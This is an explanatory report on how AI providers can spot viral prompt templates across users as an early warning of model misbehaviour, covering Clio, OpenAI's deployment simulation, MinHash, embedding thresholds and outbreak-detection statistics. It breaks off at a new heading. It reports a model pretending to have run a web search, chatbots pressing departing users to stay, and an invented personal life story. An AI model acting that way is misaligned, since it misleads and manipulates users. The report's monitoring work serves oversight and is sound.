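# Monitoring prompt trends across all users as an early warning of AI model misbehaviour

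## What prompt trends are and what a provider can see

A prompt is the text that a person sends to an AI model. A prompt trend is a rise over time in the number of people who send the same prompt or a similar one. Usually these people are copying a template, a reusable request that people share, often with a few words changed. The company that runs the model (its provider) keeps records of most of these conversations, so it can in principle notice a template spreading and check how the model answers it. Because a model tends to answer similar requests in similar ways, a template that draws an unsafe answer once may draw similar answers for thousands of people who copy it within days.

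In the autumn of 2026, TikTok users began telling ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that they were about to delete the app, and then posting its reply. The influencer Alexandra Cross brought this "fake goodbye" to a wide audience with a video that some viewers took for a real, lonely farewell until she explained the joke, according to IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026). The replies were long and personal. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes one that went back through months of a user's chats, including a pregnancy and a newborn's sleep logs, and ended with "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." One repost on X passed 14 million views, but views are a poor guide to how many people sent the message themselves, which only OpenAI could count.

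Most of the people posting were probably just having fun, but some senders mean it, and their messages look the same as the others. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* describes a protest campaign, begun in February 2026, that urged people to cancel their subscriptions and delete the app for political and ethical reasons. Other people want to leave but find it hard. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026) reports panic and heartbreak among users who ended relationships with AI companions. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model, roughly 27 percent of the posts in a study covered by The Decoder contained signs of a personal bond with the model. 404 Media, reporting on the lawsuit over the suicide of a ChatGPT user, Austin Gordon, quotes messages in which the chatbot returned Gordon's declaration of love and invited him to keep coming back. Gordon was talking to earlier models,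 so his conversations are not evidence about the model behind the 2026 farewells, but they show why a provider might want to know what its current model writes to someone who is trying to stop.

Screenshots can't be used to settle that, because people post the funniest or most touching replies they get and may have chosen the warmth themselves. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's newer models let users pick a "friendly" style and adjust the chatbot's enthusiasm. OpenAI could compute a more useful measure from its records: the share of all replies to this message that press the person to stay or return, counted separately for users who never changed those settings.

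### Misbehaviour and misuse

Misbehaviour is model output or action that breaks the provider's standards for the model, whatever the user intended. Misuse is use that breaks the provider's rules for users, whether or not the model complies. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for grouping similar conversations with its model, Claude. The system found a large group in which many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on one topic. Each conversation looked like an ordinary marketing request and broke none of Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between accounts did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

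OpenAI has documented the reverse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Users had not asked for this and had broken no rule. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and the study measured it at about 35 cases per 100,000 in real conversations with the later GPT-5.4. Any one user would rarely see it, but at ChatGPT's scale it adds up to many misleading answers.

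Under these definitions, the fake goodbye replies count as misbehaviour if they break OpenAI's standards for what a model may write to a user who is leaving. The commenters who found the replies creepy may be right, but their reaction does not show that the replies broke those standards.

### Four kinds of trend

Many trends are harmless fashions. The Daily Dot's *Women are asking ChatGPT to reveal their most unhinged question of 2025* reports that in December 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for the most ridiculous thing they had asked it that year. *Descríbeme en una palabra* (Espinoza, 2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 790,000 users had joined an Instagram tag inviting them to have ChatGPT describe them. In early December, *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) reported another wave, in which users asked the chatbot to mock them based on their past conversations. A provider that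 raised an alarm at every sharp rise would spend much of its time on fashions like these. They resemble the fake goodbye, which also asks the model to say something personal based on the user's history, except that in the fake goodbye the user announces that they are leaving.

Other trends consist of questions that test models, such as a riddle or a request to count the letters in a word, which people try on each new release to see whether it still fails. Williams and colleagues had a model sort conversations into real use and tests, and it labelled 5.38 percent of ordinary ChatGPT conversations as tests. On the researchers' informal reading, many of those were users trying out the model's abilities, but others were students with school assignments, so the figure is only a rough estimate of how common informal testing is. A wrong answer to a riddle is an error and perhaps an embarrassment,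 but it seldom breaks a safety standard.

Some trends consist of deliberate requests for harmful output. Tamkin and colleagues report a large group of conversations in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. A much more public example is the wave of requests in 2025 and 2026 for Grok, xAI's model, to produce sexualised edits of photographs of real people.

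Prompts that bring out a fault the user did not seek are the remaining kind, and the hardest to catch. The prompt looks innocent, so a filter that checks only prompts won't flag it, and the user may not notice the fault or may enjoy it. El Imparcial's *Estoy asustadísima; nos dio su Instagram y hasta nos dijo dónde trabaja* (2026) reports a possible example from July 2026, when a couple said that ChatGPT had claimed to live in Santiago de Chile, to have a partner and to work in a flour factory. This is only one couple's account of one conversation, but it would be part of a trend if thousands of people opened a chat in the same way and got an invented life story.

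A template can move from one category to another. The fake goodbye started as a fashion and may now belong with the unsought faults. A provider cannot tell which category it belongs to from the prompt alone, because the difference is in the model's answers.

### How templates travel

Most of the trends that outsiders hear about spread on social media. A screenshot or caption shows the request along with the reply, so it both promotes the trend and shows people how to join it. The "most ridiculous thing" prompt spread on both TikTok and the forum site Reddit. News sites also pass on templates. *Pídele a ChatGPT una crítica honesta y sin filtro de ti* (Ríos, 2026), published by the Spanish-language outlet Infobae, described a trend and gave readers the prompt needed to join it. People shorten, personalise and translate the text as they share it, so a provider that searched for one exact sentence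 would miss many of the copies.

Automated accounts spread templates differently. In Anthropic's search-engine and role-play cases, software ran many accounts that worked together. This complicates the definition of a trend, which is based on the number of people, because the provider's records show the number of accounts. Five hundred accounts sending one template in an afternoon could be five hundred curious users or one operator with a script, and each calls for a different response.

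Prompts can also pass between AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The best-known setting is Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for agents only, which opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) gives the site's own count of more than 2.8 million agents and notes that agents on the site are also used elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. The worry is that an agent could in principle carry habits from Moltbook into that other work. Templates did spread on the site, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) mentions "Crustafarianism", a mock-religious style of talk about memory and identity, but adds that public traces cannot show how much of it came from the agents and how much from people prompting them.

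The evidence for spillover is weak so far. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that information rarely left the platform. It also found that firm constraints in the agents' instructions changed their behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored softer guidance. So when thousands of agents start doing the same thing at once, an edit to a shared instruction file is at least as plausible an explanation as imitation.

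### What the records hold and what analysis leaves out

For an ordinary consumer chat, the provider can usually see the whole conversation, the account behind it, the time and the version of the model that answered. It may also hold material that no user sees. For example, Williams and colleagues let their graders (AI models instructed to label another model's answers) read the answering model's full reasoning when they looked for deceptive or otherwise misaligned actions. The records do not show where a user found a template. Tamkin and colleagues also note that conversations cannot definitively establish what a user intended and do not show what the user did afterwards.

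Published analyses cover much less than the records. The OpenAI study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" versions of its GPT-5 models. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise (the business product), Codex (the coding agent) and the API, through which other companies' software calls the model. Conversations with file attachments were left out because the processing software could not handle them. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent this filtered set of conversations.

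Anthropic's published results likewise cover only individuals on its Free and Pro plans. For safety investigations, the company also runs Clio on part of its API traffic, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to particular accounts. This monitoring still excludes some customers, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations. If a published study leaves out some users, that is therefore weak evidence that the company does not monitor them, though outsiders have little other evidence.

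These exclusions affect some trends far more than others. The fake goodbye is a short text message in a consumer app, which is the kind of use both companies study. OpenAI's sample would have excluded a template that asked people to upload a photograph. Templates that circulate among agents would mostly be missing from both companies' published results, because agents typically reach their models through an API.

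Sampling further reduces the number of bad replies an analyst can see. Suppose that 20,000 people send a template in a week when the service handles 500 million conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about 40 of theirs. If one reply in twenty is bad, the sample would include about two bad replies, which an analyst could easily miss. Williams and colleagues give a more extreme example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Clio will not find an isolated case of extreme misuse either, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

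Providers have no records of some uses of their models. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained network, and run it on a private machine, so the developer has no conversations from that use to analyse. When a prompt template spreads across several companies' chatbots, each company sees only its own share of the rise in its use.

A provider monitors the traffic it can see in several steps. It groups differently worded prompts that amount to one template, and counts how many people send that template each hour or day. It detects an unusual rise by comparing the count with a baseline, the level of use it would normally expect. It then judges a sample of the answers against its own standards. If they fall short, it looks for the cause, because bad answers can increase when more people send a prompt or when a new model handles it worse. OpenAI's deployment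 simulation, in which an unreleased model answers old conversations, is relevant to the second possibility. Finally the provider responds, perhaps by changing the model or blocking the template, though it sometimes takes no action if the trend is a joke. Published studies mostly test single steps. Tamkin and colleagues have evidence on grouping, and Williams and colleagues on measuring how often answers go wrong. But the steps depend on one another. If the grouping splits one template into ten small groups, for example, the provider may never detect a rise in its use.

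## Grouping differently worded prompts into one template

Suppose one person sends a chatbot "Describe me in one word", another sends "describe me in ONE word!!", and a third sends "Based on all our chats, what single term sums me up?" To count the people who have joined this trend, the provider has to recognise all three messages as copies of one template. It can compare the exact text, measure how many short sequences of words two prompts share, or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. Exact comparison needs the least computation but misses the most copies. Comparing embeddings finds more copies but also matches prompts that only resemble the template.

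### Exact matching

A program puts each prompt into a standard form, for example by converting it to lowercase and removing punctuation. It then turns the result into a short code (a hash) and counts how often each code appears. "Describe me in one word" and "DESCRIBE ME IN ONE WORD!" get the same code. Because the program doesn't compare prompts with each other, it can process a day's traffic in one pass. It also almost never groups prompts that don't belong together.

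Exact matching works well for text that people paste from a news article or that a script sends unchanged. It fails when people fill in a template with their own name or job, because every completed copy gets a different code. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) gives a sense of how much exact matching can miss. Broder grouped more than 30 million web pages and found 12.3 million that closely resembled at least one other page. Only 5.3 million of those were in groups of identical pages. The other 7 million were in groups that also contained edited copies.

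Chat prompts may be harder still, since people often retype them. *SemanticALLI* (2026), a study of how to reuse a model's earlier work, found no exact matches among 500 test prompts, while embeddings matched 194 of them to an earlier prompt. Those prompts were a challenge set for the system, though, so real traffic probably contains more exact copies.

### Overlapping word sequences

A program can also split each prompt into short overlapping sequences of words and count the sequences two prompts share. "Describe me in one word" contains the pairs "describe me", "me in", "in one" and "one word". "Describe me in one sentence" contains the first three of these and "one sentence". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of different sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences that appear in either. These two prompts share 3 of 5 pairs, so their similarity is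 0.6.

With three-word sequences, the same two prompts share only 2 out of 4, because one changed word breaks every sequence that contains it. Broder notes that longer sequences are better at detecting changes in word order, but small edits can lower the similarity too much. This effect is much weaker for long templates. If someone changes one word in the middle of a 40-word template, 35 of its 38 three-word sequences stay the same, and the similarity is still about 0.85.

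Comparing every prompt with every other would take too long. *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on the problem, gives the example of a million documents, which form half a trillion pairs. At a microsecond per pair, a laptop would take almost six days to compare them all. MinHash, a technique that originated in Broder's paper, avoids most of this work.

The program works as if it had a list of every possible word sequence in random order. For each prompt, it records the first sequence on the list that the prompt contains. Two prompts get the same record exactly when, among the sequences that occur in at least one of them, the one listed first occurs in both. Each of these sequences is equally likely to be listed first, so the chance that the two records match is the Jaccard similarity, s. The program repeats this with, say, 100 random orders, which gives each prompt a signature of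 100 entries. The share of entries on which two signatures agree is an estimate of s.

A step known as banding then picks out the pairs worth checking. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r entries and treats two prompts as a candidate pair if they agree on every entry in at least one band. They agree on all r entries of a given band with probability sʳ, so they fail in that band with probability 1 − sʳ and in all b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that they become a candidate pair is therefore

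1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of 5 entries, two prompts with a similarity of 0.8 match on all 5 entries of a given band with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. They match in at least one band, and so become a candidate pair, with probability about 0.9996. At a similarity of 0.4, these probabilities fall to about 0.01 and 0.19.

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate pair (b = 20, r = 5) |
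|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 |

The program then compares the full signatures of each candidate pair, or the texts themselves, and discards pairs that are too different. Missing a similar pair at the candidate stage is worse than letting a dissimilar one through, because the program never compares the missed pair, while the dissimilar one only takes some extra computing time. The two "describe me" prompts, which have a similarity of 0.6, would be missed about one time in five. If the provider split the same 100 entries into 25 bands of 4, the chance of catching them would rise to about 0.97, but pairs with a similarity of 0.4 would also become candidates almost half the time.

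In a large trend, a copy that the program fails to pair with the original may still pair with another copy that someone edited in a similar way. But such matches can also link prompts into long chains in which the first and last prompts are very different. Broder gives the example of a paper whose successive drafts may be roughly the same, even though draft 100 is far from draft 1. One of Broder's remedies is to compare each new text with a single representative of the group instead of with any member.

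Jaccard similarity also does badly on templates that people attach to long texts of their own, such as an instruction to criticise the essay below. If two people put the same 50-word instruction above different 450-word essays, their prompts have a similarity of only about 0.05. Broder's second measure, containment, suits this case better. It is the share of one text's sequences that also occur in the other, so the containment of the instruction in either prompt is 1. But the provider can only look for an instruction it already has, and Broder warns that estimates from small samples become unreliable when a short text sits inside a much longer one.

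Measures of shared wording can't detect a real paraphrase or a translation. For example, "What single term sums me up?" and "Describe me in one word" have no pair of words in common, so their similarity is zero.

### Embeddings and the choice of threshold

An embedding model would probably place those two prompts close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists of numbers and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The provider picks a threshold and treats any pair above it as a match.

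Much of the recent evidence on thresholds comes from semantic caches, programs that save money by reusing a stored answer when a new prompt seems to mean the same as an earlier one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) explains why no threshold can be perfect. An added condition may change what the answer should be while barely moving the prompt's embedding. If a prompt that needs a different answer scores as high as a true match, any threshold that accepts the true match will also accept that prompt. A provider has the same difficulty with a template whose effect depends on one added clause, because ordinary requests without the clause may be as close to the template as reworded copies of it are.

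*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured the trade-off between match rate and error rate on a test set built from LMArena prompts. At a threshold of 0.80, the cache found a match for 99.7 percent of prompts, with an error rate of 11.4 percent. At 0.99, it found a match for only 36.1 percent, and the error rate fell to 2.7 percent. Short search queries were much easier to confuse, with an error rate of 34.3 percent at 0.80. Viral prompts are often short too, so their error rate may be closer to that of search queries. These rates only partly reflect the errors that matter to a provider grouping prompts, because two people who ask for a one-word description need different answers but are using the same template.

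A threshold also can't be carried over from one embedding model to another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that with MiniLM, a typical query had a similarity of about 0.55 to its nearest neighbour. With another model, gte-base, even random pairs scored higher than that on average, so a threshold of 0.55 would have matched nearly everything. The comparable setting for gte-base was 0.85.

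The best public example of this method on prompts that people share is Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. The study covered 355,575 of these comparisons from May to December 2024. For each prompt, the researchers found the most similar earlier one and counted the two as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7. They chose that threshold by reading examples and judging when two prompts were the same request.

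About 75 percent of each day's prompts were new, meaning they had no close match on any previous day. Many of the rest were greetings, which made up 2.1 percent of the data, or questions that people use to test models. The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of 8 August. OpenAI had just updated GPT-4o, and many of the top prompts on those days were versions of "how many r's are in strawberry". A fairly simple similarity check on ordinary traffic therefore revealed a prompt trend, although the researchers were looking back over months of data, not trying to raise an alarm in time.

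Duplicates also often came from one person sending the same prompt several times to compare more models. The study's figures for these repeats are hard to use because it gives 65 percent both as the share of prompts seen before and as the share that were unique. Still, these repeats are a good reason to count people, or at least accounts, instead of messages.

With a looser threshold, Arena would have reported fewer new prompts and might have merged the strawberry question with questions about the letters in other words. A tighter one would have counted some rewordings as new and made the August surge look smaller. A provider can miss a trend if its threshold is too loose or too tight. Suppose 2,000 people a day start using a new template. If loose grouping merges the template with 40,000 ordinary requests, the group grows by only 5 percent. If tight grouping splits it into 50 groups, each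 gains about 40 people, too few to stand out.

The grouping threshold may not have to be very precise. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested a system that groups prompts with a common structure and writes a small program to answer each group. High thresholds produced many groups too small to learn from, and low ones mixed different kinds of prompts, but results stayed good over a moderate range. This result comes from one test dataset, so a provider would still have to check its threshold on its own traffic.

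### Extracting templates from chat logs

Grouping gives a provider a pile of similar prompts, but it would also like to have the template itself. Luo, Shen and Wu, in *LPDetective* (2025), extract templates from chat logs in order to stop automated accounts from wasting a chatbot's computing power. Their program works in five steps:

1. It groups messages by the sender's fingerprint, a set of technical features that helps to recognise a user who has not logged in.
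2. Within each group, it measures the edit distance between every two messages. This is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer message.
3. It merges the closest messages into clusters, and stops when the two most different messages in a merged cluster would be more than a set distance apart. The researchers settled on 0.05, or roughly one changed character in twenty.
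4. It compares the messages in each cluster, keeps the text they share and puts a wildcard where they differ. For instance, many messages asked the chatbot to plan an advertising campaign for an Amazon seller and differed only in the product. The program turned them into one pattern with a gap for the product name.
5. It checks new messages against the stored patterns and adds up a risk score, and the system refuses a message if the score is high enough.

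The main test used 118,000 messages sent to Microsoft's Bing Copilot on one day in March 2024. Bing's existing detection rules attributed 33,294 of them, or 28.2 percent, to bots. Judged by those labels, LPDetective found 93.4 percent of the bot messages, and 94.6 percent of the messages it flagged came from bots. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.940, compared with 0.865 for the next best method, a trained language model called XLNet. LPDetective took about 0.3 seconds per thousand messages, while XLNet took 52. On two smaller sets of ChatGPT conversations that engineers had labelled by hand, LPDetective scored 0.931 and 0.947.

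These are strong results for catching bots, but detecting a template that thousands of people copy from TikTok is a different problem. LPDetective looks for repetition within one sender's messages, but a person who joins a trend may send the prompt only once. When Luo and colleagues removed the fingerprint step and clustered all the messages together, the F1 score fell to 0.855. Even that score is little evidence of how well the method would detect viral prompts, because the test labels only separate bots from humans. If LPDetective had found a template popular with real people, the test would have counted it as a mistake.

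The distance limit is probably too strict for human copying as well. "Describe me in one word" and "Describe me in one sentence" have an edit distance of about 0.30, six times the limit. Raising the limit to 0.30 lowered the F1 score to 0.762 because the clusters became too mixed to yield useful patterns. A provider could still group the copies by some other method, then use the later steps to extract a pattern with gaps and find more copies with little computation.

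### Clio

The original example of a provider grouping its own traffic is Clio, Anthropic's 2024 system. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, and Clio then groups the answers rather than the prompts themselves. Tamkin and colleagues describe the process in detail.

Facets are answers to questions about a conversation. A simple program can work out some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, such as what the user wants overall, a small Claude model writes a sentence or two, leaving out names and other private details. An embedding model then turns each of these summaries into a list of 768 numbers.

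Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k clusters. It starts with k points as centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. The researchers found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations form a continuous spread with few natural gaps. They adjust k to the size of the dataset and keep the exact values secret, because people running coordinated accounts could use them to work out how much traffic to send without forming their own cluster.

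A larger Claude model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the description fits the members and sets them apart from their neighbours. Finally, the system builds a hierarchy. It groups similar clusters, has Claude propose broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and repeats until a manageable number remain at the top. An analyst can start with a heading such as writing assistance and work down to a cluster of a few hundred conversations.

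To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects, such as financial planning. Clio placed 94 percent of them under the right subject, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. On a similar set of chats about harmful subjects, it placed 84 percent correctly. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also lowered the quality of the artificial chats. They also checked real conversations by hand and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

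All of these tests measure whether Clio gets the subject right, not whether it can group the copies of one template, which is a much narrower task. A system could put every request for financial advice under the right heading and still split the copies of a viral finance prompt across a dozen clusters.

Even at 2024 prices, running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, of which $45 paid for the model that reads and summarises them. At that rate, a service with 500 million conversations a week could summarise and cluster all of them for about $244,000 a week, so cost alone need not limit a large provider to small samples.

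The best evidence that this approach can expose a template comes from Anthropic's abuse cases. In the role-play case, Clio grouped conversations that shared a complex prompt structure into one large cluster, and authorised staff then examined the accounts and concluded that they were coordinated. Anthropic removed the accounts for the coordination, since it does not usually ban an account for a single piece of explicit content. It found the search-engine spam network in a similar way in late September 2024. In a third case, investigators looked into heavy traffic from several accounts and found people reselling access to Claude.

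Tamkin and colleagues add that a simple text search would have missed several of these operations because of the formats they used. Finding them is a real advantage of grouping by meaning. But the paper doesn't report how many accounts were involved, how long the operations had been running or how many others Clio missed. The cases show that the method can work, but not how often or how early. They also involve coordinated accounts, which tend to produce more uniform prompts than people following a trend.

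### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and described a trial with outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May of that year. The teams wrote the questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams saw only the resulting clusters and totals.

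The results depended heavily on how the teams worded their questions. A poorly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the researchers had no way to notice because they could not read the conversations. They had tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there failed on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld one whole set of Oxford's results because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had distorted them.

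Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives guidance on reading the clusters and acknowledges the system's weaknesses. It notes that the 2024 accuracy figures apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody has validated the clusters in the same way for questions about how the model behaved. Three weaknesses matter most for a provider that wants to track templates: the clusters follow topics, change from run to run, and tend to lose small groups.

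### Topics can hide templates

Sometimes a template and a topic are the same thing. Clio found a small cluster of people counting the r's in "strawberry", and nearly everyone in it must have been asking the same question. People wrap other templates, such as a paragraph telling the model to take on a certain character, around requests of every kind. If one person uses the same template for a tax question that another uses for a recipe, a system that groups by topic will put the two conversations in different clusters. A topic cluster can also mix a template with other prompts. One about leaving ChatGPT could contain the fake goodbyes together with sincere ones and practical questions about closing an account.

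Asking about the user's prompting style instead of the topic in the first step might help, because it would bring similarly built prompts closer together. Tamkin and colleagues mention this option but give no accuracy figures for it, and they don't say which question exposed the role-play accounts.

Some evidence suggests that shared wording can survive the summaries even when nobody is looking for it. In a privacy test of the 2026 results, outside experts linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the tool's own text. A tool that sends the same instructions for all its users is in effect spreading a template. Anthropic plans to keep less of this phrasing in the descriptions, which is sensible for privacy but would make templates harder to spot in the published clusters.

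### Clusters change between runs

According to Anthropic, two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Claude may describe the same behaviour in slightly different words, which can split one topic into several clusters. A small cluster may also contain several unrelated activities. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10 percent of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

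This means a provider can't track a trend just by comparing cluster sizes from one day to the next. Suppose 900 people use a template on Monday and the system puts them in one cluster. On Tuesday 1,000 people use it, but the system splits them into clusters of 550 and 450. An analyst who follows the larger cluster would see a fall of more than a third, even though use of the template grew.

One remedy is to use clustering only to find templates. Once an analyst has found one, the provider can write a fixed definition of it and count every conversation that fits. The definition could be a text pattern like LPDetective's, or a yes-or-no question that a model answers about each conversation, which Clio already supports. Anthropic similarly recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. The provider can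 also apply the definition to records it still has from earlier weeks to see when the rise began. But people keep rewording popular prompts, so a fixed definition will gradually miss more copies, and the provider has to keep clustering to find the new versions.

### Small groups disappear

In its first days, a template may have too few copies to form its own cluster. In the earlier sampling example, only about 40 copies reached the analyst. The published cost estimate for Clio assumes an average of 100 conversations per cluster, and at that size the 40 copies would probably be absorbed into a larger cluster on a similar topic. The research version of Clio also drops or merges clusters below a minimum size to protect privacy, but Anthropic does not apply this measure in its safety investigations.

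A provider can improve its chances of finding a template by filtering conversations before clustering them. For example, if it first selected only conversations in which people talk about deleting the app, a goodbye template could make up a large part of what remained. But the provider needs some idea of where to look, and it may not get one from the early copies of a new template.

The simpler methods have an advantage here. Unrelated people almost never write the same 60 words, so even 40 identical copies of a long prompt would stand out in an exact count, however varied the rest of the sample. MinHash would find them nearly as well if people had changed a few words. Short prompts are harder because many people write things like "describe me" without copying anyone, so the provider has to know how many such messages it normally receives.

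## Detecting an unusual rise

If 60 people send a chatbot the same template in one day, the provider can't tell whether that is a lot until it knows how many people normally send it. It also needs a rule for how far above this baseline a count must rise before someone investigates. Health agencies have the same problem when they count, for example, the people who arrive at emergency rooms with a fever. *Statistical methods for the prospective detection of infectious disease outbreaks* (Unkel, Farrington and colleagues, 2011) reviews the many formulas that turn such counts into alarms. A provider could apply the same formulas to the number of people who use a template each day. But researchers tested them on real or simulated health data, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they would work on prompts.

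### The EARS methods

Before 2001, most of these formulas needed at least five years of past data. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) explain in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* that after the anthrax letters of that autumn, health departments wanted something they could set up quickly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a tool, the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), that can start with about a week of past data. It offers three methods, C1, C2 and C3.

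C1 takes the counts from the previous seven days and works out their mean and their standard deviation, which measures how much the counts usually vary around the mean. The score is

(today's count − mean) ÷ standard deviation

and C1 raises an alarm if the score is above 3. C2 uses the same formula but skips the two most recent days, so its baseline runs from nine days ago to three days ago. C3 takes the C2 scores for today and the previous two days, subtracts 1 from each, counts any negative result as zero and adds them up. It raises an alarm if the total is above 2.

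Suppose the number of people using a template each day over ten days is 40, 38, 45, 41, 37, 44, 42, 46, 52 and 60. C1 and C2 give very different scores for the tenth day.

| Method | Baseline counts | Mean | Standard deviation | Score for 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 45, 41, 37, 44, 42, 46, 52 | 43.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| C2 | 40, 38, 45, 41, 37, 44, 42 | 41.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

C1 and C2 both raise an alarm, and so does C3, because the tenth day alone adds 5.5 to its total. C1 scores much lower than C2 because its baseline includes the counts of 46 and 52, which may already be part of the trend. Those counts raise the baseline's mean a little and its standard deviation a lot. If 66 people used the template on the eleventh day, C1 would drop to 2.6 and its alarm would stop, while C2 would climb to 7.0.

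The gap matters most when growth is gradual. If use of a template grows by a steady 10 percent a day, it nearly doubles each week, yet C1's score stays at 2.1 and never raises an alarm. C2's score is 3.6, which is high enough to raise one. Growth would have to reach about 40 percent a day to trigger C1. *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods* (Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee, 2008) reports the same effect in simulations. When large outbreaks lasted longer, C1 missed more of them, because the outbreak had become part of the baseline. C2's two-day gap avoided most of this problem.

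Hutwagner and colleagues compared C1, C2 and C3 on 56,000 artificial sets of daily counts, most of which contained outbreaks. C1 detected 60 percent of the outbreaks, C2 71 percent and C3 82 percent. C3 also raised slightly more false alarms, on about 4.6 percent of days without an outbreak, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the other two.

All three methods estimate the standard deviation from only seven numbers, which can be misleading. In the example, the C2 score is as high as 6.5 largely because the daily counts happened to vary very little in the first week. If an average of 41 people a day decided independently to send the prompt, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.4, the square root of 41, and 60 would be only about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

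In *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance* (2009), Tokars, Burkom and colleagues tested several remedies. They added artificial cases to real records and set every version of C2 to raise alarms on 1 percent of days. On data from US military clinics, the original version detected the added cases 40.6 percent of the time, and the best version 82.0 percent. The best version used a 28-day baseline, a higher minimum for the standard deviation, separate baselines for weekdays and weekends, and an adjustment for the total number of visits. On data from hospital emergency departments, the improvement was smaller, from 40.2 to 64.8 percent.

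Researchers working with New York City's data adopted only two of these changes, the minimum standard deviation and the adjustment for total visits. According to *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, they left out the longer baseline because it barely improved predictions of the expected count. Tokars and colleagues had also found little improvement there, but in their tests the longer baseline helped by making the standard deviation steadier. Comparing expected counts doesn't measure that benefit.

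### The Farrington method

Many European health agencies use a method that Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996) published in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*. It compares the current week with the same time of year in earlier years:

1. The program collects the counts from comparable weeks. For week 45, these might be weeks 42 to 48 of each of the past five years.
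2. It fits a trend to them, log μ = α + βt, where μ is the expected count in week t. It assumes that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is φμ, with φ at least 1, so the counts must vary at least as much as they would by chance.
3. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, which may have been outbreaks, and fits the trend again.
4. It predicts the current week's count and calculates an upper limit, U.
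5. It raises an alarm if the actual count is above U.

Unkel and colleagues give the formula for the limit as

U = μ × [1 + ⅔ z √((φμ + V) ÷ μ²)]^(3/2)

V measures the uncertainty in the estimate of μ, and z sets how rare a count must be to raise an alarm. With a z of 2.58, about one quiet week in 200 would raise a false alarm. The powers of ⅔ and 3/2 allow for the lopsided spread of counts, which can't fall below zero but can rise a long way.

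A provider could apply the formula to the ten-day example by treating the first seven days as the comparable weeks and assuming no trend. Then μ is 41, φ is 1 and V is 41 ÷ 7, or about 5.9. The limit is 59.8, so the count of 60 is just high enough to raise an alarm.

A later version of the method uses all the past weeks except the most recent 26, and allows for the seasons directly. It leaves out those 26 weeks for the same reason that C2 skips two days. According to *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), this makes the method less likely to miss an outbreak that started recently. The UK Health Security Agency fits its version to five years of data, as *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* describes.

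No chatbot provider has five years of comparable records, because ChatGPT is only four years old, and most templates are much younger. The method is better suited to broad, lasting kinds of request, such as homework help or questions about medication. It also tests each week separately, so it can miss a run of weeks that are all slightly high.

### Cumulative sums

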